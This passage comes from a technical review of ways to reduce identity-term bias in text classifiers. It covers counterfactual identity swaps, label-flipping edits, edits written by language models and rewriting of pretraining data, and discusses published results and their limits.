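Suppose, for example, that two harmless versions of a sentence score 0.02 and 0.11. Because both scores are low, the ordinary loss for the pair is only about 0.14, and further training on the copies will barely bring the scores closer. But their logits are −3.9 and −2.1, so with λ = 1 the penalty adds 1.8, about thirteen times as much. Augmentation may also have spread the association with toxicity from one term to another, as in the "homosexual" and "heterosexual" calculation. After augmentation, the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02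 to 0.11, while the score for "Some people are gay" fell only from 0.98 to 0.82.

After masking, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly flag both. The classifier had learned to treat the placeholder like an average of all the terms it replaced, and the placeholder scored 0.54 on its own. With the strongest penalty, both sentences scored 0.14, well below the threshold.

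None of the methods helped much with terms left out of training. The researchers held back 12 single-word terms to test this. The strongest penalty reduced the gap by 99% on the terms used in training, but by only 16% on the held-out terms, from 0.091 to 0.076. Augmentation reduced the held-out gap by 4% and masking by 1%.

The methods hardly affected overall performance, with AUCs between 0.962 and 0.964. But with masking and the stronger penalties, false negative rates became less equal and the classifier missed more toxic comments that contain identity terms. Only the weakest penalty improved every measure in the table, so it looks like the best compromise here, even though it left half of the original gap.

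Garg and colleagues also tried to protect asymmetric pairs, in which the two comments deserve different scores, by applying the penalty only to harmless comments. But the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, so the classifier gave both comments in a pair nearly the same score. Training had made the vectors of the identity terms so similar that the network could hardly tell the terms apart in any comment.

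### Swapping in ordinary text

Swapping identity terms is harder in ordinary text than in template sentences. In December 2025, Görge and colleagues tried it on a 50-million-token collection of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles that resembles a language model's training data. They swapped gender, age and religion terms, and replaced the original sentences instead of adding copies.

They measured balance with a demographic representation score. For M groups it is

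DR = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of identity terms − 1/M|

The score is 0 if all groups appear equally often. In this collection, 592,243 words referred to men and 235,461 to women, or 72% and 28%, so the score for gender was 0.22.

The simple method takes sentences that mention the most common group and, with 50% probability, replaces the term with a random one for another group. For gender, it uses part-of-speech tags to tell whether "her" is a possessive or an object pronoun. The context-aware method skips sentences that contain a year or a word such as "president", "war" or "century", because swaps there tend to create factual errors. A language model chooses the replacement word in 80% of cases, and the program picks it at random in the rest, for variety. A language model then checks whether the new sentence is grammatical and factually sound. The program also estimates how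 many sentences it has to change to balance the groups, and aims for that number.

One person judged a sample of 100 sentences for each attribute.

| Attribute | Method | Sentences changed | DR before | DR after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Simple | 190,000 | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender | Context-aware | 80,000 | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | Simple | 18,000 | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
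| Age | Context-aware | 1,300 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Simple | 6,100 | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion | Context-aware | 1,200 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

For gender, the context-aware method changed fewer than half as many sentences, got more of them right and left the groups more balanced. For age and religion, it hardly changed the balance, because it rejected nearly all the possible swaps. The last column also counts leaving a sentence alone as correct if a swap would have spoiled it. The 78% for age therefore comes mostly from sentences the method was right to leave alone, since it changed only 2% of the sentences that mention age.

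Görge and colleagues attribute the difference to how people use these words. English speakers have to choose "he" or "she" even when gender is irrelevant, so "The engineer said she would review the code" works equally well with "he". Writers seldom mention age or religion unless it is relevant. One news item in the collection was about a teacher whom a Catholic school had fired after an obituary named her female partner. The context-aware method changed the school to a Hindu one. The sentence is still grammatical and looks normal, but it now attributes the firing to a school of the wrong religion.

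### Whether models improve on swapped text

Görge and colleagues then tested whether the balanced text produces less biased models. They fine-tuned three open language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on gender-swapped text from which they had also removed the strongest stereotypes. Unlike most earlier researchers, they fine-tuned each model on the original text as well, to separate the effect of the swaps from the effect of extra training.

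The table shows results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. RedditBias compares how predictable sentences about different groups are to the model. HONEST counts hurtful completions, and CrowS-Pairs measures the share of sentence pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. BBQ measures stereotyped answers to questions that don't contain enough information to answer.

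| Fine-tuning text | RedditBias (best: 0) | HONEST (best: 0) | CrowS-Pairs (best: 0.5) | BBQ (best: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.75 | 0.147 | 0.641 | 0.112 |
| Original | −1.16 | 0.124 | 0.603 | 0.016 |
| Simple swaps | −1.41 | 0.117 | 0.631 | 0.056 |
| Context-aware swaps | −1.55 | 0.121 | 0.625 | 0.077 |

Both swapped versions improved on the untouched model on all four benchmarks. But the model fine-tuned on the original, unbalanced text did better than either of them on three. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on this kind of text rather than from the swaps. For the two smaller models, swaps helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

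A simpler test did show an effect. The researchers had the models complete phrases such as "The engineer is a" and counted male and female words in the answers. For ten stereotypically male occupations, the male share of these words was 80% after Llama 3.1 8B trained on the original text and 53% after it trained on the context-aware swaps. But for ten stereotypically female occupations, the female share rose from 60% to 74%. The swaps had only changed male terms to female ones, so they added female engineers to the text but no male nurses. Swapping terms in both directions, as in the standard procedure, should avoid at least part of this problem.

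This is weaker evidence about classifiers than about chatbots. The models were trained to continue unlabelled text, and the fine-tuning data was tiny compared with their pretraining data. In a labelled dataset, swapping directly weakens the link between an identity term and the category. Still, a test of swapping on a pretrained classifier should include a version fine-tuned on the original data, without swaps.

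### Using fewer copies

Copying every example that mentions a group can nearly double the training set, and some copies do more harm than good. One alternative, from Hall Maudslay and colleagues, is to swap the terms in each document with a probability of 50%, replacing the original instead of adding a copy. The dataset stays the same size, and its word counts look more natural than those of a fully duplicated corpus, where nearly every word occurs an even number of times.

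A more selective method is to keep only the copies that are likely to change the classifier. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues, in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, train a model for one pass through the data and then score each example by how much the model's output changes when the gender changes:

GE(x) = ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

g is the model's logits, one for each category, and the bars denote the length of the difference between the two sets of logits. "Okay king of the Wikipedia Nazis" scored 0.36 and "Kate you stupid woman!" scored 0.11. A sentence with no gendered word always scores 0 because its copy would be a duplicate.

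They keep a random 30% to 50% of the original examples and up to 50% of the copies, choosing those with the highest scores. The resulting dataset is at most half the size of the fully augmented one. They tested this with BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets of sexist or toxic comments. In every case, changing the gender in template sentences had less effect on the share that the model flagged than it did with full augmentation or random replacement. AUC fell by no more than 3% compared with the original model.

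The improvement was small in absolute terms, because the original models' results for men and women differed by only a few percentage points. The comparison also favours pruning, because Zayed and colleagues tried up to 18 combinations of percentages and reported the fairest one that met their AUC limit, whereas full augmentation has no such settings to tune.

A more basic problem with ranking copies this way is that a large change in score can mean either that the model is biased or that the two versions deserve different labels. If a model correctly gives "That's so gay" a much higher score than "That's so straight", the mislabelled copy goes to the top of the list. A person should probably read the highest-ranked copies before they are used for training.

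### Four ways of writing the copies

*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* compares four ways of generating swaps for the same classifier. The researchers started with 2,649 Dutch posts containing one of 85 terms for social groups. They wrote their own list of terms instead of translating an English one because the groups that people attack differ between countries. Moroccans, for instance, are a common target in the Netherlands.

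In the dictionary method, a program replaces a term only with another of the same kind and part of speech, such as one gender noun with another. The likelihood method tries every term on the list and keeps a new sentence only if the language model GPT-2 assigns it at least as high a probability as the original. This is meant to avoid asymmetric pairs. For example, in "all Moroccans should go back to their country", "Turks" is a more plausible replacement than "Germans" because Turks are also a minority targeted by this insult. In the other two methods, a large language model writes the new posts, choosing replacement terms either from the list or freely.

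The researchers fine-tuned BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on each set and tested it on template sentences, half of them toxic. The gap in the table is calculated from the model's predicted labels, not its scores. The last column shows how much error rates differ between groups.

| Method | Posts generated | Gap, toxic sentences | Gap, harmless sentences | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
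| None | 0 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Dictionary | 20,393 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.36 |
| Likelihood | 49,104 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Language model with list | 21,562 | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Language model, free choice | 15,175 | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.18 |

All four methods nearly closed the gap on harmless sentences but widened it on toxic ones. The researchers suspect the gap widened because unrealistic swaps added noise. It may also have widened because the original model labeled far more posts offensive. That model caught 91% of the offensive posts in ordinary test data, compared with 80% or 81% after fine-tuning on the swaps. When a model flags nearly every toxic sentence, its rates for different groups are almost bound to be similar, so missing more of those sentences leaves room for a larger gap.

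The likelihood method had the best results for fairness, but it produced grammatical errors and unnatural phrases such as "coming out as young". The language models wrote better Dutch but made stranger mistakes. When given the list, the model changed an idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", into "to make someone white". When free to choose, it replaced a football club's colours with levels of education.

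Natural copies therefore don't seem to be essential for a fairer classifier. But the likelihood method generated more than twice as many posts as any other, so its advantage may come from the amount of data. The comparison also lacks the control that Görge and colleagues recommend, a model fine-tuned again on the original posts without any swaps, so some of the improvement in all four rows could come from the additional training.

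## Training on edited examples whose label changes

Researchers also use "counterfactual" for a method that is almost the opposite of identity swapping. People edit a text as little as possible until its correct label changes, then add the edited text to the training set with the new label. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data (CAD), which is easy to confuse with CDA, the usual name for identity swaps.

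The last row of this table shows an example of such an edit from *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021). The middle row shows the same sentence after an identity swap.

| Version | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Females should not commentate on sport | Sexist |
| Identity swap | Males should not commentate on sport | Sexist |
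| Label-flipping edit | AI should not commentate on sport | Not sexist |

A classifier trained on the first two sentences learns to treat "females" and "males" alike. One trained on the first and third learns that the word "females" makes the sentence sexist. That is true of this sentence, but the classifier may also label "Females commentate on sport" as sexist.

### Rewriting film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton popularized the method in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They drew 2,500 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and gave each review to two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers had to reverse the review's sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65.

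Some workers changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others inserted a word such as "predictable" or put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. The researchers checked every edit and rejected about 2%. They accepted neither edit for 60 reviews, which left 2,440 pairs, each with an original review and an edited version. They used 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

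The table shows how accurately BERT and a linear classifier, the support vector machine (SVM), judged the original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, edits | BERT, originals | BERT, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edits | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

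The SVM trained on original reviews was no more accurate than guessing on the edited ones, so it must have relied heavily on words that the editors left unchanged. Training it on twice as many original reviews barely helped. BERT's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because it had already learned from its pretraining text that many of these words have little to do with opinion.

Training on the combined set removed the influence of words such as "horror", "script", "minutes" and "jesus", which linear models had treated as negative, and "romantic", "my" and "especially", which they had treated as positive. The naive Bayes weights from the Wikipedia example show why. Suppose "horror" occurs in 60 negative and 20 positive reviews, in a set with equal numbers of each. Its weight towards "negative" is ln(60 / 20) = 1.1. If editors reverse the sentiment of all 80 reviews but keep the word "horror",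 the combined set has it in 80 reviews of each kind, and its weight is ln(80 / 80) = 0. The editors don't need to know beforehand which words are a problem, whereas an identity swap needs a word list.

Training BERT on the combined set instead of the same number of original reviews also raised its accuracy on other kinds of text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

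### A theory of why it works

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain these results with a small linear model. Let x₁ be the opinion a review expresses, x₂ its genre and y its label. Only the opinion affects the label, but opinion and genre share a hidden cause z. (Perhaps horror films tend to have small budgets, which also makes them worse.) With all coefficients set to 1, the model is

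x₁ = z + u₁

x₂ = z + u₂

y = x₁ + u₃

where the u terms are random noise. A linear regression that sees x₁ perfectly gives it a weight of 1 and gives genre a weight of 0. But a classifier trained on a few thousand reviews reads opinions imperfectly, which amounts to adding more noise to x₁. If that noise has variance v, and z and the u terms all have variance 1, their formulas become

weight of opinion = 3 / (3 + 2v)

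weight of genre = v / (3 + 2v)

With v = 1, the classifier gives opinion a weight of 0.6 and genre a weight of 0.2. With v = 10, the weights are 0.13 and 0.43, so the classifier relies mostly on genre. Editing makes each genre appear equally often with each label, which removes the connection between genre and label. Genre then gets no weight, however poorly the classifier detects opinions.

The researchers call this analysis speculative, since real text doesn't divide neatly into two variables, but their experiments supported one of its predictions. When they substituted random words for the passages that people had marked as showing the sentiment, an SVM's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell by about 29 points. When they replaced everything else instead, accuracy rose by 1.5 points on Yelp but fell by about 10 on film reviews like those in the training set. The unmarked words had therefore helped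 only on the kind of text the SVM was trained on.

### Edits that cover too little

The theory assumes that the editors change everything that matters to the label, but Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that they seldom do. Even in the film reviews, two workers who edited the same review overlapped on only about a quarter of the places that either of them changed.

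Joshi and He give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes two children eating pizza. "The two children are eating something" follows from it, and an editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". All the other words, including "two", now appear with both labels. A simple classifier trained on this pair gives them no weight, so it misses the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three". Training on such pairs doesn't teach the classifier to distinguish relevant words that no editor changed from irrelevant ones. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that if the edited features carry too little of the real signal, training on the edited examples is worse than leaving them out.

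They then trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples, each with one type of edit, and tested it on several types.

| Training examples | Tests with inserted words | Tests with replaced words | Tests with changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Each type of edit helped on tests of the same type and hurt on the other two. This pattern didn't hold on a set of yes-or-no questions, where training with replaced words beat training on the unedited data on every type of test.

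Joshi and He found that accuracy on inference examples from other sources rose as they mixed in more types of edit, with the total number of examples fixed. But the edits helped only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples; in larger sets, the same number of ordinary examples worked better. The benefit also depended on the pretrained model. Edits raised BERT's accuracy slightly, from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

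Editors can also strengthen a misleading cue. In the inference data, sentences with "no" or "not" were already mostly contradictions, and the edits made this imbalance worse. On sentences that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. For sexism and hate speech, editors often use the names of groups.

### What happens to false positives

In 2021, Sen and colleagues sorted existing edits by type and found that 79% of the sexism edits added or removed a gendered word. Classifiers trained on the edits did better on posts from a new source. For sexism, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) rose from 0.56 to 0.66. But a linear classifier trained on the edits also ranked gendered words and slurs higher among its signs of sexism and hate. Sen and colleagues counted this as progress, because such words are more relevant to sexism than "football",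 which the ordinary classifier had picked up, but they warned that it could lead to more false positives.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* by training BERT and a logistic regression on ordinary posts, and again on sets in which edited posts replaced some of the originals. Edits made up half of the hate-speech set, some turning hateful posts into non-hateful ones and others the reverse. For sexism, only edits from sexist to non-sexist existed, and they made up a quarter of the set. The models were then tested on real posts from another source that contained gendered words (for sexism) or identity terms (for hate speech), and separately on HateCheck, with only its section about women used for sexism.

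| Task and test | Model | Macro F1, without and with edits | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | BERT | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism, real posts | Logistic | 0.51 → 0.56 | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% |
| Hate speech, real posts | BERT | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech, real posts | Logistic | 0.40 → 0.58 | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% |
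| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic | 0.44 → 0.53 | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic | 0.52 → 0.61 | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% |

Macro F1 rose in all eight comparisons, but the false positive rate also rose in seven. In the first row, the classifier caught far more sexism and wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless posts. F1 improved because over half of the test posts were sexist. If a site had 1,000 posts with gendered words and only 100 were sexist, then at the same error rates the edits would raise the number of sexist posts caught from 36 to 67, and the number of harmless posts flagged from 144 to 333.

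The sentence about sports commentators shows the cause. When an editor replaces "females" with "AI", every other word appears once with each label, so "females" is the only word in the original that the classifier can link to sexism. The same process that stopped the film classifier from relying on "horror" leaves this one relying on the gendered word. It is then more likely to flag posts by people who use such words to describe their own experience of sexism.

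Part of the increase may occur because the classifier flags more posts of every kind. If the scores of sexist and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width, the error rates in the first row correspond to an AUC of about 0.67 without edits and 0.71 with them. On that assumption, a developer could raise the threshold and get a slightly better classifier than the one trained without edits. Sen and colleagues don't report AUC, or false positive rates for out-of-domain posts without gendered words, so the study can't show how much the gap between posts with and without those words grew.

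The exception is BERT on HateCheck's hate-speech sentences, where both error rates fell sharply. The sentences that only the new model classified correctly included many friendly statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". In the hate-speech data, 55% of the edits changed an emotional word and only 23% an identity term, so BERT was trained on many pairs in which the feeling changed but the group stayed the same. The logistic regression was trained on the same data, but its false positives rose from 45% to 50%. BERT's improvement didn't carry over to real posts.

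A further experiment tested whether the type of edit mattered. Edits made up a fifth of each model's training examples. Some models had only edits to gendered or identity words, some had only other edits, and some had equal numbers of both. On HateCheck, the models with only identity edits had the highest false positive rates for both tasks. Mixing the two kinds of edit lowered the rate for hate speech without reducing F1.

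The published figures for posts from the same source as the training data show a similar but smaller effect. Among posts with gendered words, the logistic regression wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless ones after training on gender edits, 25% after training on the mixture and 24% after training without edits. For BERT, the rates were 29%, 25% and 21%. In these tests, both classifiers wrongly flagged fewer posts after training on the mixture than on gender edits, but neither did better than when trained without edits.

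### Edits written by language models

Human editing is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits for sexism and hate speech with those of ChatGPT and two smaller models, Polyjuice and Flan-T5. Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each model for each task. Across the three models, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate-speech edits did not change the correct label. For ChatGPT alone, the figures were 14% and 42%. One failed edit changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a sexist generalisation but would enter the training set as a non-sexist example if nobody checked it.

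On posts from other sources, classifiers trained with ChatGPT's edits performed almost as well as those trained with human edits. Human edits worked best for hate speech, while a mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. But the problem with identity terms remained, because a common way to make a harmless text hateful is to add the name of a group. Sen and colleagues warn that such edits strengthen the link between identity terms and hate, and advise having people check machine edits before they are used for training.

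Newer systems change labels much more reliably. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text, a classifier labels the edited version, and the model tries again if the predicted label hasn't changed. When Llama 3.3 70B edited news articles classified by topic, a single attempt changed the predicted label 42% of the time. Repeated attempts, with the model criticising its own edits, changed it 90% of the time but altered the text more. Training on the edited articles improved accuracy, but Wang and colleagues didn't test social bias.

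This method of checking edits could be dangerous for a biased toxicity classifier, because the editing stops when the classifier changes its prediction, whether or not the correct label has changed. Suppose the original example is an insult containing "gay". Deleting that word might lower the toxicity score enough to stop the editing, although the remaining text is still an insult. The training set would then contain two insults, one with "gay" labelled toxic and one without it labelled harmless, which would reinforce the original bias.

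### CoBA and several cues at once

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CoBA*, try to prevent this kind of problem by deciding which words have to stay before changing anything. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model breaks a text into short statements of subject, predicate and object, such as "I, love, this burger".
2. Several classifiers each pick the words that most affect their predictions. Words that a majority pick count as relevant to the label. Words that only a minority pick count as suspect, and the developer can add others, such as a list of gendered words.
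3. The language model rewrites the statements with relevant words so that the label changes, and keeps those with suspect words.
4. The program swaps gendered words, shuffles the remaining statements and deletes a few.
5. The language model turns the statements back into ordinary text.

CoBA therefore combines a label-flipping edit with an identity swap and drops the rule that edits must be minimal. Jin and colleagues tested its effect on gender bias by training BERT further on film reviews, with and without the new texts. On CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is 50%, the new texts lowered BERT's score from 59.7 to 52.0. On StereoSet, a similar benchmark, the score fell from 58.6 to 51.4. On a third benchmark, WikiBias, where higher is better, the score rose from 69.1 to 75.4.

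These improvements are large, but they measure the pretrained model's preferences between sentences. The experiment doesn't show whether a sentiment or toxicity classifier built on that model would treat men and women more equally. It also doesn't separate the effect of the gender swaps from that of the label changes, so the swaps alone may explain most of the result. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only two genders and didn't check the accuracy of the rewritten texts in detail.

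The vote can also miss biases that the classifiers share. It treats a cue as suspect when classifiers disagree about it, but classifiers trained on the same skewed data may well share a bias. If most of them rely on "gay", CoBA will count the word as relevant to toxicity and may rewrite it along with the insult, unless the developer has put it on the suspect list. To reduce social bias with this method, someone still has to know which words to protect.

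### When to use label-flipping edits

The method is most useful when a developer has fewer than about 2,000 labelled examples, needs the classifier to work on new kinds of text, and can't list the irrelevant cues in advance. Sentiment analysis of reviews fits this description well. The method also suits a moderation queue where people read every post the classifier flags and missing abuse is worse than reading some harmless posts.

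Training on edited examples whose label changes is a poor choice for a site that deletes posts automatically and gets complaints that harmless posts about some group disappear. Swapping identity terms or adding harmless text to the training data addresses that complaint more directly. The risk of deleting harmless posts is greatest when most of the edits insert or remove the group's name. A developer who still wants to use the method could tell editors to leave identity terms alone and change what the text says about the group, for example from "Females should not commentate on sport" to "Females should commentate on sport".

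Even perfect edits of this kind may not be enough to remove the bias. Of the roughly 639 Wikipedia training comments with "gay", 368 (58%) are toxic. If editors added a copy of every comment, edited to reverse its label but keep the word, half of the comments with "gay" would be toxic, still about five times the share in the whole dataset. If they added harmless rewrites of only the toxic comments, the share would be 37%. The developer would still have to add harmless comments or change the weights, and choose a new threshold using real posts that mention the group.

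## Changing the data behind pretrained language models

Few developers can change the general corpus behind a pretrained language model, and retraining the model is expensive. It therefore matters how much of a classifier's bias comes from that corpus and how much from the task's labelled examples.

### Whether bias survives fine-tuning

The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over to the classifiers built on it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* by fine-tuning RoBERTa on two datasets, the occupation biographies (with pronouns removed) and the Wikipedia comments.

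They measured bias before and after fine-tuning. For occupations, the first measure compares how strongly the pretrained model expects "she" and "he" in sentences such as "[pronoun] is a nurse":

pronoun bias = ln[P(she | nurse) / P(she)] − ln[P(he | nurse) / P(he)]

P(she | nurse) is the probability of "she" in that sentence, and P(she) is its probability with the occupation hidden. Dividing the first by the second corrects for a model that gives one pronoun a higher probability regardless of occupation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "nurse" doubles the probability of "she" from 0.3 to 0.6 and halves that of "he" from 0.6 to 0.3. The bias is then ln(2) − ln(0.5), or about 1.4.

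For identity terms, the researchers had the model complete sentences such as "gay people are …" and used a sentiment classifier to score how negative the 20 most likely words were. After fine-tuning, they compared recognition rates for women and men in each occupation, and false positive rates for comments with each identity term.

The pretrained model's bias correlated with the classifier's bias at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. The same stereotypes probably occur in both the general corpus and the task data, which would produce a correlation even if no bias transferred from the pretrained model to the classifier. Steed and colleagues therefore altered the pretrained model to see whether the classifier's bias would change too.

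The most drastic change was to skip pretraining and fine-tune a network with random weights. Its bias across the 28 occupations still had a correlation of 0.93 with the pretrained classifier's. Another change, SentDebias, removes gender information from the model's word embeddings. It reduced the pronoun bias as intended, but the classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones.

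The Wikipedia results are less clear. The correlation was 0.64, and skipping pretraining slightly reduced the median bias, though not the bias against "gay". But the network without pretraining classified only 67.4% of the comments correctly, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one. Since roughly nine in ten Wikipedia comments are harmless, a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would have done better than 67.4%. The biographies are a fairer test because the accuracies were closer, at 80.4% without pretraining and 86.3% with it.

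A regression then compared the two possible sources of bias. For occupations it had the form

ln(women's recognition rate / men's recognition rate) = b₀ + b₁ × pronoun bias + b₂ × share of women in the task data + adjustments for the sentence template and model version

Reducing the pronoun bias by 0.3, about what SentDebias achieved for nurses, was associated with only a 0.5% rise in the ratio of recognition rates. The ratio was 6.5% higher for an occupation with 10 percentage points more women. For identity terms, a one-standard-deviation increase in negative sentiment was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, and a 10-point increase in the toxic share of mentions with a 6.3% higher rate. Ten points is a small difference, because the toxic share of comments with a given term ranges from about 3% for "bisexual" to 58% for "gay".

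### Why deleting examples may not help

Steed and colleagues deleted biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, and found that the classifier's bias stayed much the same. Its pattern across occupations had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. Balancing the task data should have removed the bias if those data explained most of it.

For toxicity, Steed and colleagues deleted comments that mention identity terms. Even after they had deleted every such comment, the pretrained classifier's bias still had a correlation of 0.93 with its original bias. Without pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09. The pretrained classifier also labelled the word "gay" toxic on its own. They suspect that RoBERTa had learned the association from abusive uses of the word on the web, so the association didn't depend on the task data.

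So pretraining does matter, at least for words missing from the task data. Deleting comments gives a pretrained model no evidence against an association it already has. Adding harmless comments should therefore work better, although this experiment didn't test that.

The correlations may also understate how much balancing helps, because they show whether the same groups come out worst but not by how much. If balancing halved every gap, the correlation with the original gaps would still be 1. Steed and colleagues' own regression links a 10% cut in a term's mentions to a 7.2% lower false positive rate, even with pretraining. Han and colleagues measured the size of the gap directly and found that balancing men and women within occupations reduced it from 16.0 to 9.7 percentage points. But Steed and colleagues' charts for individual occupations also show little change in the size of the gaps,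 so the two studies disagree to some extent.

Another option is to fine-tune the pretrained model to reduce its bias, rather than edit its embeddings. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes fine-tuning a model on one task with a method that reduces bias, replacing its final classification layer, and then fine-tuning it on another task without further steps to reduce bias. Steed and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such an intermediate step can reduce bias in later tasks. The extra step might be worthwhile for a company that builds many classifiers from one model.

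### Prompted models keep their bias

Prompting a language model to classify text does not change its weights, so no task training overrides what it learned from the general corpus. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the bias of prompted models follows their bias before prompting.

The researchers used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to decide who "she" is. The bias for each occupation is how much more often the model picks that occupation when the pronoun is "he" than when the pronoun is "she". They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to each answer, and then by asking it a multiple-choice question, with and without worked examples.

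For four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94. Asking the models to reason step by step made no real difference. On questions about other groups, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality. The researchers tried several prompts meant to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

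Here too, the amount of bias fell even though the correlation was high. Prompting roughly halved the average bias of Llama 3 70B, from 22.0% to 9.9% with a plain question and 11.2% with examples, but hardly changed the direction of the bias for each occupation. Most of the remaining bias came from ambiguous sentences, in which either answer is grammatically possible.

Sivakumar and colleagues present their results as a correction to earlier work, including that of Steed and colleagues. They argue that earlier studies used different measures before and after adapting the model, which could hide a real connection. The criticism is fair, but their own test is much easier to pass because it uses the same sentences and weights both times, so it would be surprising if the answers were unrelated. Steed and colleagues, by contrast, retrained the model on hundreds of thousands of labelled texts. The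 two results are compatible if fine-tuning replaces much of a model's bias with that of the task data and prompting doesn't.

### Rewriting both kinds of data

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) changed the general corpus and the task data separately, which allows a direct comparison. To build a better tool for identity swaps, they first had 524 crowd workers rewrite 98,583 passages over five months, changing the gender, race or age of a person in each one. They then trained a language model on these examples.

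The resulting program takes a passage, a word in it that refers to a person, and a new group, and rewrites everything that has to change. In a passage about Queen Victoria and her mother, it produced "King Victor" and changed the pronouns for Victoria but not those for her mother. A rule-based program turned "kiss her friends cheek" into "kiss him friends cheek", while the trained one correctly wrote "his".

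Qian and colleagues used the program to rewrite RoBERTa's pretraining corpus, replacing passages instead of adding copies, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on it from scratch. They also rewrote the training data for several language tasks, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To measure bias, they rewrote the test examples and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed. The table gives the average over five tasks for two sizes of pretraining corpus.

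| Data rewritten | Predictions changed, 16 GB corpus | Predictions changed, 160 GB corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 4.66% |
| Pretraining corpus only | 4.25% | 3.57% |
| Task data only | 4.08% | 3.23% |
| Both | 3.39% | 3.19% |

With the larger corpus, rewriting only the task data achieved almost all of the improvement. Rewriting the pretraining corpus as well reduced the figure by only 0.04 points more. With the smaller corpus, each change alone achieved less than half of the combined effect. Rewriting 160 GB of text and training a model from scratch takes far more resources than rewriting a few task datasets, so the task data seem like the better place to start.

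The differences are small, though. The sentiment results are all multiples of 0.51%, which implies a test set of about 196 sentences. If so, either kind of rewriting reduced the number of changed predictions from five to two with the larger corpus, and using both reduced it to one. With the smaller corpus, rewriting only the task data raised the number from two to six.

The researchers also used the same program to write both the training data and the test data. If its output has quirks, such as using certain names more often, a classifier trained on that output has an advantage in the test. Tests that don't depend on the program gave mixed results for FairBERTa itself. With the larger corpus, its CrowS-Pairs score for gender improved from 55.0 to 51.5, where 50 is ideal, but its score for race worsened from 53.9 to 57.6.

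Rewriting the data hardly reduced accuracy. With the larger corpus, the original model averaged 84.3 on six tasks, compared with 84.7 after rewriting only the pretraining corpus, 83.9 after rewriting only the task data, and 84.1 after rewriting both.

### Swapping pronouns during pretraining

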